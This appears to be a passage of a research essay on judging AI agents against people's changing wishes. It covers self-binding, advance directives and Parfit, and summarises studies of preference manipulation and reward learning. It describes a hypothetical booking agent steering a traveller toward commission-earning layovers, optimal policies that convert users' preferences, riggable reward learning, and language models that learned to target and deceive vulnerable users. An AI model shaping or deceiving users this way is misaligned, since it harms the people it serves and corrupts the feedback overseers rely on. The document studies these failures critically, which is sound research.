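Laibson calculates how much a person might value being bound. In one version of his model, with β at 0.6, a consumer whose savings are slow to access would demand a one-off payment equal to 9% of output before agreeing to a system of instant credit. But Laibson measures her loss by her preferences at the time of the switch, which explains why she would want to be bound, but not why her later self should have to accept it. According to Laibson, American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that penalizes a person for failing to save, because the other party has lost nothing.

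In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues for counting the wish held at the time of acting. He describes a responsible agent who regards whatever preferences she will act on in future as her own, even if she now wishes they were different, and so leaves future decisions to her future self. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007), he argues that opportunities to make a series of individually reasonable choices have value even if the series ends in a clear loss. On this view, the traveller would be entitled to take the €100 and regret it.

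Sugden accepts that some people want constraints, for example against cravings for addictive products, but he considers them exceptions. He is also writing about public policy, where the issue is whether the law should hold people to their earlier wishes. The traveller's agent, by contrast, works only for her, and she asked it to restrain her. If it always obeyed her latest message, she could never get that restraint.

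The verifier can learn something from the terms of her instruction. If she only said "wait for the €150", her later message replaces it, as a new instruction normally would. If she added "even if I ask you to take the €100", she foresaw the later message and told the agent to keep waiting anyway. She probably did not foresee the broken boiler, though, and an agent that refused her the money for repairs would be applying her words to a case she had not considered. Strotz thinks this kind of uncertainty explains why people do not bind themselves more often.

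A delay may work better than a refusal. The savings in Laibson's model are hard to spend only because a sale takes one period to go through. If the agent would release the traveller from her plan only a month after she asked, then at month 1 she would be choosing between €100 and €150, both at month 2. She would have no reason to ask unless her circumstances had changed.

### Advance directives in dementia

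Ulysses recovers his earlier wishes once the ship has passed the Sirens, but a person with advanced dementia will not recover theirs, so it is much harder to choose between that person's earlier and later wishes.

Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, recounts the best-known case, from Ronald Dworkin's book *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student described Margo, who had advanced dementia, as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had signed an *advance directive*, instructions for how doctors should treat someone who can no longer decide. In it she refused all treatment except palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought such a life lacked things that make life worthwhile, including self-awareness. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*,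 ask what should happen if she gets pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

Dworkin argues that the directive keeps its authority. He distinguishes a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her interest in living by her own convictions about what makes a life good. Margo still has pleasant experiences, but she can no longer form or revise such convictions, so the ones she held when she signed it still apply.

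In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons for limiting directives: people may not be well informed when they sign, they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and following their instructions may harm the person who now has dementia.

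*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers the point about prediction by arguing that people constantly make decisions without knowing how things will turn out, and that it would be paternalistic to set aside Margo's decision for that reason. The strength of this answer depends on why she signed. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, her happiness shows that she was wrong about something her decision depended on, and her informed wish might have been different. If she thought that a life without self-awareness was not worth prolonging, however pleasant it was, she could still have signed even if she had foreseen her happiness.

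Some philosophers would deny that the woman with pneumonia is the person who signed the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin considers the view that a person survives only if enough of her memories and personality do. On that view, the directive would be one person's instruction to let somebody else die. Dworkin himself thinks personal identity survives dementia.

The possible standards give different results in the three cases:

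| Wishes that count | Compensation | Ulysses | Margo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When instructing | Wait for €150 | Keep him tied up | Withhold antibiotics |
| When the agent acts | Take €100 | Untie him | Give antibiotics |
| On looking back | Wait, if she no longer cares which month the money came | Keep him tied up | None, as she cannot look back |
| A weighting of all | Depends on the weights | Keep him tied up, unless his wish during the song has great weight | Depends on the weights |

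The answer "when the agent acts" fits Margo's case least well, because she may have no wish about antibiotics. A doctor who treats her relies on her evident enjoyment of life, which is closer to what Gabriel calls her interest or well-being than to a wish.

### Past desires and changing selves

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. In his view, identity consists in physical and psychological connections, and a past commitment binds a person less as those connections weaken. Margo's directive could then gradually lose authority as her dementia progresses. Parfit's view gives little help to a traveller who wants to escape last month's instruction, because almost all her connections to her earlier self are intact.

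Parfit returned to the subject in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I may want this only if I still feel like swimming then. Parfit also imagines a desire without this condition. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he went on wanting it. Now he has no desire to be one. He expects most people to agree that the old desire gives him no reason to write poems.

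Using Parfit's distinction, the verifier can ask the traveller at month 0 whether she wants the €150 only if she still wants to wait when the time comes. If so, taking the €100 at month 1 does not go against her earlier wish. If not, the two wishes conflict, and the poet example suggests that the earlier one does not take priority just because it was unconditional. But Margo's directive is harder to dismiss than the poet's youthful ambition, because he has considered his old desire and given it up, whereas Margo has never reconsidered hers.

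Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, would count the wishes of every self. He developed his view while deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he came to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. His book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that a person should rely on her present beliefs about what will happen, but value the outcomes by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

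The compensation example can illustrate the method, although Pettigrew is mainly concerned with changes deeper than impatience. At month 0, waiting is worth 25 more to the traveller than taking the €100. At month 1, it is worth 25 less. Suppose she counts every euro equally when she looks back from month 2, so waiting is worth 50 more. If the three moments have equal weight, the average is (25 − 25 + 50)/3, or about 17 in favour of waiting. If month 1 has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the average is 2.5 − 20 + 5 = −12.5, and she should take the €100.

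So the result depends on the weights, which the verifier would need to justify. Adding up the figures also assumes her selves value money on a common scale. Strotz compares this to the old difficulty of weighing one person's satisfaction against another's.

### Changes of mind and hindsight

A parent may look back on an adoption and approve of it because raising the child changed her values. Pettigrew discusses this problem when writing about nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) and credits it to L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. A person looking back also knows how things turned out, and the verifier has to separate this knowledge from a change in what she wants.

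If the traveller decides on Thursday evening that she would rather go to Porto, she has changed her mind. If she goes to Lisbon, gets stuck there in a strike and says she should have gone to Porto, she may still want what she wanted on Thursday, a pleasant weekend, but she is judging her choice by what she has learned since. An agent can respond to a change of mind if it hears about it in time, but it cannot respond to news that does not exist yet. Even a real change of mind is no evidence about the agent's earlier aim if it comes after the agent has paid for the ticket. It affects only what the agent should do next, such as asking for a refund.

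Großmann illustrates his warning about intentions reconstructed after the fact with an imagined AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on outcomes would make it misaligned in retrospect, even though the system itself had not changed.

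He adds that such a standard has no clear time horizon. The traveller may be furious about the layover on Friday night but laugh about it by Christmas. If a verifier relied on her retrospective verdict, whether the agent passed would depend on when the verifier asked her.

The standard he advises fixing in advance could be the traveller's wish at the time of instruction or a rule about which later wishes count. For example, she could tell the agent at month 0 to follow her latest instruction, but to take the €100 only if she has an emergency. The verifier would then know in advance how to treat her message at month 1, and could check whether the agent had good reason to believe she had an emergency.

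Few people give an assistant rules for what to do if they change their minds. If the traveller has given none, the verifier can reasonably presume that a new instruction replaces an old one, because people expect this when they ask someone to run an errand. The presumption depends on the person understanding what she is cancelling. It would cover a traveller who switches from Lisbon to Porto, but not one who is delirious with fever and tells the agent to cancel everything.

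## When the AI shapes the wishes it is judged by

People often change their minds for reasons unrelated to an assistant, but an assistant can also cause the change. Suppose the traveller's agent earns a commission on tickets with long layovers. For months it sends her cheerful articles about nights in airports and congratulates her whenever she accepts a slow connection. It then books the €60 flight to Lisbon, which she would have refused before the articles began. She reads and understands the whole itinerary, including the 22-hour wait, says she is delighted, and still likes the booking a year later.

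Her approval is a **self-ratifying endorsement**, which is approval of an AI's conduct that the conduct itself produced. Every approval of a booking trivially depends on somebody having made the booking, but this agent also changed the standard by which she judges it. A verifier who shows her the ticket under neutral conditions will not detect this, because nothing is wrong with the display or her information.

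The political theorist Jon Elster described something similar in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called such wishes *adaptive preferences* because they unintentionally adjust to what a person can get. He doubted that satisfying them shows that a society serves its members well. Nobody gained when the fox changed its mind, but an agent that shows the traveller only long layovers may get better ratings once she has learned to like them.

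Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for an AI system's influence on the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it. His advice to fix the target in advance would work for this traveller, since the verifier could use the wishes she had before the articles started, but it does not work in every case.

### A model of wishes that an AI can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores what happened. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. The reward function represents what the human wants, and it never changes.

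Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this model to people whose wishes change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* consists of:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of cognitive states the person can be in, which cover anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions for the AI
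- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The transition function allows the AI's actions to change what the person wants. Because each cognitive state has its own reward function, the same person can score the same act differently in different states. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under the reward functions of all the cognitive states she could reach.

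In one example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to each step at which the system does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Once converted, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing him more. In each state, he wants the system to follow the preferences he has in that state even when he is in the other, so it is unclear which preferences the system should follow.

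Suppose the system scores each step by the wishes Bob has at that step. The natural Bob judges the first conspiracy theory, which costs 100 points, but the converted Bob judges all the later ones. Over *H* steps, the totals are:

Always influence: −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

Never influence: 10*H*

| Horizon | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
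| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 5 steps | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 50 |

Influence has the higher total once *H* exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2, so it is optimal at any horizon above two.

One could object that if the conversion is so bad, the natural Bob should have scored it low enough to outweigh all the later steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's. Adding their scores also assumes that both Bobs use a common scale. Pettigrew's weighted average makes the same assumption about a person's different selves.

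A theorem in the paper covers a wider class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of wishes and the AI can switch her from the first to the second, but not back. Suppose the AI can get a higher average score per step by her new wishes after the switch than it could ever get by her old ones without switching her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under this way of scoring will switch her, because making the switch can lower the total score by only a limited amount, while the gain repeats at every later step. This holds whether the new wishes are better or worse for her, as long as they are easier to satisfy.

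A system that plans only one step ahead would leave the natural Bob alone, but a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender gains by offering clickbait, but the user then becomes disillusioned with its later recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would account for that loss.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Fixing the target in advance means scoring every step by the wishes the person had at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others. It fails in a case they call the *writer's curse*, adapted from Parfit's example of the man who once wanted to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then become a poet and dislike the life.

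The table shows the optimal policy under each rule, assuming Bob starts as his natural self and his horizon is longer than two steps.

| Rule | Wishes that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
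| Natural-shift | Those he would have had by then without the AI | Do nothing | Influence |
| Constrained | Those he has at that step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Those he has now, counting only the next step | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, none of which may be worse served than by doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

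The initial rule protects the natural Bob, but it makes the assistant push Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though the unhappy poet he becomes scores each step at −10 points. The rule ignores changes in a person's wishes, yet it gives the assistant a reason to change Derek's, because he can only get what he wants by becoming someone who no longer wants it. The rule's effect also depends on when the assistant first learns the person's wishes. If it meets Bob after his conversion, it will keep him converted, and if he recovers, it will convert him again. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

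Under the final rule, a person's earlier objections do not count if they are content at the end, so converting Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one. For Derek, the optimal policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, presumably so that his old ambition returns by the end and he admires his years as a poet.

The natural-shift rule is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI, so under this rule the AI also pushes him into poetry. The myopic rule has the same result, because the ambitious Derek welcomes the first push. Under that rule, the AI would also keep feeding Bob conspiracy theories if he already believed them. How well the privileged rule works depends on which wishes somebody picks, and picking Derek's ambition gives the same result as the initial rule.

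Only the constrained rule and ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) leave both men alone without anyone having to pick the right wishes. ParetoUD rules out any policy that scores lower than doing nothing by any of the wishes the person could come to have. From the rest, it picks a policy for which any alternative that scores higher by some of those wishes scores lower by others. Over three steps, the natural Bob would give constant influence −300 points and doing nothing 30, so ParetoUD excludes constant influence, even though the converted Bob would give it 300 and doing nothing −300.

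These two rules achieve this by being very cautious. In most of the paper's examples, the constrained rule permits only inaction, and ParetoUD often gives the same result. The rules could prevent an AI from helping people who want to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the problem may have no straightforward solution, although they point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

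### Questions that steer the answer

An AI that learns what a person wants by asking can influence the result through its choice of question. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. In their example, a child who could become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is assumed to be easier. The child's influence over the answer depends on what the parents would say:

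- If the parents agree, but the child does not know on which career, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot alter. The learning process is *uninfluenceable*.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. The process is *unriggable*, because the child cannot make its preferred answer more likely. But if the parents happen to disagree, the result still depends on which one it asks.
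- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose the career by choosing the parent. The process is *riggable*.

In the riggable case, the child would ask its mother even if asking lost it a point whichever career it ended up with, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that scored higher by its own learning rule if it never asked. Both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the rule gave each career a weight of one half until the agent asked. The agent pursued the banker's money without asking, which earned 4.9 points by that rule but −0.1 by the doctor's goal.

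An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns a point if the other side wins. The chance that a win for white will earn the point is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program benefits from reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

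A booking agent may be able to manipulate a traveller's answer without saying anything false. Suppose she would say yes to both "Shall I save you €80?" and "Would you rather avoid a night in the airport?", even though the two answers lead to different bookings. If she forms her preference as she answers, the agent can determine that preference by choosing which question to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. Suppose an agent must pursue a goal written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent cannot affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is what somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent could still tamper with the envelope but would gain nothing. For the traveller, the corresponding goal would be the flight she would have chosen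 if the agent had never spoken to her.

However, people must define such a goal carefully before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The traveller's envelope might also contain nothing about layovers if she would not have formed a wish about them on her own.

### How much AI systems change people

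These models show that an AI could benefit from changing people's wishes, but not that real systems do. In 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues, reported that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave normally with everyone else. The language models are now old and the users were simulated, but the incentive in Bob's example did produce the corresponding behaviour.

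Several studies from 2026 measure changes in real people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

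| Acts discussed | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot kept to non-moral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion worked, and the effects were still there two weeks later. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so some of the movement could be due to chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and they might have done the same if they had noticed the persuasion.

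Chatbots can also influence people without being told to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city their partner did not want to move to. Before writing, 150 of the adults talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without promoting any values or recommending a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

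Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about their own values, with answers from 1 to 6. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal rather than social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the model. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma might explain some of the effect. If the models did cause the shift, they did so despite their instructions. So a verifier who finds that an agent has changed its principal's priorities cannot infer that the agent intended to change them.

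*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether using an AI makes people want to use it again. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

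Most of the difference came from the conversations with humans, whom participants found less judgmental than they had expected. In the human group, the share choosing the AI fell from about 62% before the chat to 45.5% after it. In the AI group, about 68% had already chosen the AI before the chat, so the difference doesn't show that the AI won people over.

A trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI provides better evidence. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would discuss a personal issue with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would discuss it with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Among those assigned to non-personal topics, neither share changed much. However, the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It excludes people who used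 the chatbot too little, who may have liked it less.

This could be self-ratifying endorsement, since talking to the AI made people want to talk to it more. It could also be ordinary learning, since people in the experiments rated the AI's emotional support more highly after trying it than they had expected to. They may have wanted more of it for that reason, without having been tricked.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be disempowering its users. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though it was more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Claude sometimes validated users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and sometimes wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word.

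Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a verifier who relied on user ratings would favour the most concerning ones. But they measured only that potential, not whether what users wanted had changed. The higher ratings may only mean that people like an assistant that agrees with them.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

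Teachers and therapists also change what people want, and people pay them to do it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. She thinks AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An agent that books only the kind of trip the traveller has always liked might prevent a legitimate change, by never giving her the chance to discover that she enjoys night trains.

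A verifier cannot separate these cases using only the scores in a model. Carroll and colleagues assign the same numbers as Bob's to Diana, who is lying tired on her couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana would score the nudge −100, but once it has energised her, she scores further nudges 100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule that depends only on the numbers can do both. The verifier needs to know how the change came about, and could apply several tests.

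**Disclosure.** A verifier could ask whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it honestly. A teacher can usually explain what she is doing without making it less effective, but the articles about airport nights would probably have had less effect if each had mentioned the agent's commission. However, a warning may not protect people from influence they would reject. Rahman and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them.

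**Reversibility.** A change can be objectionable even if it is easy to reverse, as Bob's conversion is, though it would reverse if nothing were done. Learning to read is hard to reverse and usually welcome. Even a brief change can have lasting effects if the person buys a non-refundable ticket before it wears off. Whether the person could have stopped the process while it was happening may matter more. Someone who takes a wine course has chosen to develop her taste and can leave at any time. The traveller did not ask for the articles and did not know their purpose, so she had little reason to stop reading them.

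**Endorsement by the earlier self.** The traveller would have objected to the articles in advance, and so would the natural Bob. But the tired Diana objects to being nudged, while Derek would welcome the push that makes him miserable. A more useful test is whether the earlier self permitted that type of influence. Diana may have hired the trainer when she felt energetic and told it to ignore her excuses. The traveller could allow her agent to correct her mistakes and suggest alternatives, but not to promote anything.

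A no-AI baseline compares a person's wishes with those she would have had without the AI. It can show that the AI influenced her, but not whether the influence was legitimate, since a good tutor is also supposed to influence a student. The result also depends on what the AI is compared with. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the share of people choosing an AI after talking to one was only about 2 percentage points higher than before the chat, but about 25 points higher than among people who had talked to a human. A control group shows only the average effect, so a verifier cannot use it to determine whether this traveller's approval is self-ratifying. A record of what she wanted before she used the agent would help, though her tastes may have changed since then for other reasons.

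These tests concern what happened to the traveller. The verifier can learn about the agent's aim by changing which tickets pay it a commission and checking whether its influence on her changes too. If early flights now pay the commission, and the agent stops praising nights in airports and starts sending her articles in praise of early mornings, it was probably not trying to broaden her tastes. She may still have come to enjoy long layovers, and an agent that books one for her next month could be doing what she wants.

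## Whether human intentions are as hard to verify as an AI's goals

A verifier who changes the commissions and watches what the agent does can learn about the agent's aim, but still has to find out what the traveller wants. One might argue that the verifier is comparing two equal unknowns:

1. Nobody can observe an AI's goal directly.
2. Nobody can observe a person's intention directly either, as Großmann points out.
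3. The verifier has to infer both from words and conduct.
4. So human intentions are as hard to verify as an AI's goals.

If this *parity argument* is right, even a perfect method for reading an AI's goal would remove only half of the verifier's uncertainty. The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. Astronomers rely on indirect evidence for both the mass of Jupiter and the chance of life on other planets, but they know the first far more precisely. The verifier therefore has to compare the evidence about people and AI systems one source at a time.

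### What conduct can show

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer someone's goals, represented as a reward function, from their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high score under a given reward function. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally, or nearly optimally with some random errors.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, *p*, which is whatever turns her wants into conduct, including her intelligence, biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π and has to infer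 *p* and *R* from it.

Many pairs fit the same policy. Suppose the traveller takes the noon flight whenever she has a choice between the three tickets to Lisbon. At least three descriptions of her fit this behaviour:

| Description | Value to her of the layover, 6 a.m. and noon flights | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 0, 0, 1 | Takes the flight she values most |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | 0, 0, −1 | Takes the flight she values least |
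| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Takes the noon flight whatever she values |

An agent trying to serve her should book the noon flight if the first description is true, either of the other flights if the second is true, and any flight if the third is true. Watching her for longer would not show which description is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They also prove that any reward function fits any policy, since some possible planner ignores the reward and produces that policy.

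An agent in this position can't protect itself by being cautious. Suppose it has to pick one of two tickets, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. If one is worth 1 and the other −1, picking the wrong one loses her 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin still loses her 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward function for which its expected loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

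Most people would dismiss the anti-rational traveller as a needlessly complicated idea. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, seems to support them. But if the simplicity of a description is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, the principle does not help:

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can run one on the other and get π. So a program for a pair that fits π cannot be much shorter than a program for π alone.
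2. Given π, a programmer needs only a few more instructions to describe someone who values whatever she does, or someone who would do the same whatever she valued. These descriptions are therefore about as short as any that fit.
3. To turn the true description into its anti-rational twin, the programmer puts a minus sign in front of both *p* and *R*. This barely changes the length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true description is probably longer than the trivial ones in step 2, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a buyer would have to separate this effect from her taste for chocolate. The proofs elsewhere in their argument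 assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true description could be a single character.

The result is about people, but the proofs apply to anything that has a policy, including an AI. Christiano's distinction between an assistant's motives and its competence is much the same as the one between *R* and *p*. An agent that books the 22-hour layover might be good at saving money or bad at making the traveller comfortable. The parity argument is therefore correct if conduct is the only evidence.

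### What people assume about each other

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People can't have learned these just by observing behaviour.

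Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on such assumptions. The rational traveller and the anti-rational one are both certain to take the noon flight, so seeing her take it does not change the odds between them. A verifier who thought beforehand that she was a million times more likely to be rational should still think so afterwards. Odds that high are reasonable for a person, because nobody has met someone who always takes what they like least. When the verifier considered whether the booking agent was serving her or trying to raise her spending, the starting odds were only nine to one, and even that figure was an assumption.

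*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) puts the same point in terms of information. Suppose the traveller prefers either the noon flight or the 6 a.m. one, and is either rational or anti-rational, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the combination takes two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Her choice of flight provides only one bit, but that is enough to reveal what she wants if the verifier already knows whether she is rational. The paper concludes that anyone who knows a person's behaviour and irrationalities can deduce her preferences. That cannot be true of someone who would take the noon flight whatever she wanted, but few people are like that.

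According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an observer can identify a fully rational person's reward function by designing a series of tasks for them, and researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions about rationality that this requires. The paper adds that people can also say what they want. Telling a machine that you want coffee at 8 a.m. every day is much easier than making it every morning until the machine learns the pattern.

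A request is also conduct, and an anti-rational traveller would ask for the flight she hated. To rule this out, the verifier only has to assume that people who order something usually want it. It is riskier to assume that an AI that says it has a goal usually has it. A language model learns to imitate human text, and then often learns to say what people approve of, so it might say "I'm trying to find you the best flight" whatever its goal was.

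Shared assumptions have limits even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The verifier can safely assume that the traveller is not anti-rational, but if she refuses a 6 a.m. flight that would save her €45, the verifier may not be able to tell whether she values her sleep that much or is exaggerating how bad the morning would be.

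### Asking people and asking models

Morris and colleagues found that people can describe what influenced their choices fairly accurately when the influences are in plain view. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini:

1. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
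2. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. A negative weight for ceiling height meant that the character preferred low ceilings.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The models saw which option the character took, but never the weights.
4. The models then made 50 new choices as each character, and the researchers calculated which weights best fitted those choices.
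5. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

Common sense could not help the models, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models, which had not gone through step 3, gave reports that barely correlated with the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models did much better. Training them further on correct reports for half of the characters improved their reports on the other half. It also improved their reports on 100 new characters, for whom nobody had instilled any weights.

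| Who reported the weights | Average or overall correlation | After training in self-report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instilled weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, its own weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, its own weights for new characters | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| People choosing homes (two studies) | 0.80 and 0.86 | Not tested |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | Not tested |

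Plunkett and colleagues consider the trained models about as accurate as people, but the two tasks are not strictly comparable. The people had just made 100 choices and could remember them, while the models had to report the weights behind their choices without seeing any of those choices, which probably made the task harder for them. But the models were describing how they chose when playing a character. A model might know how it chooses a flat when playing Macbeth and still be wrong about what it is trying to do for a user.

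The correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person, across nine attributes, and averaged them. Plunkett and colleagues calculated one for each model, across all 500 weights. Because those weights could be negative, a model could score well by reporting only whether a character liked or disliked each attribute. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, their average size is 50 and their standard deviation is about 57.7. A model that always reported 100 or −100, and got every direction right, would then have a correlation of 50/57.7, or about 0.87. If it got 81% of the directions right, with its errors falling at random, the correlation would be about 0.54. So the correlations alone do not show that the models could accurately report how *much* each attribute mattered.

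Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to make certain choices might, as a side effect, train it to describe them correctly. Both models are from 2024 and far behind current ones, so the results are better evidence that models can report on themselves accurately than of how accurately today's models do so.

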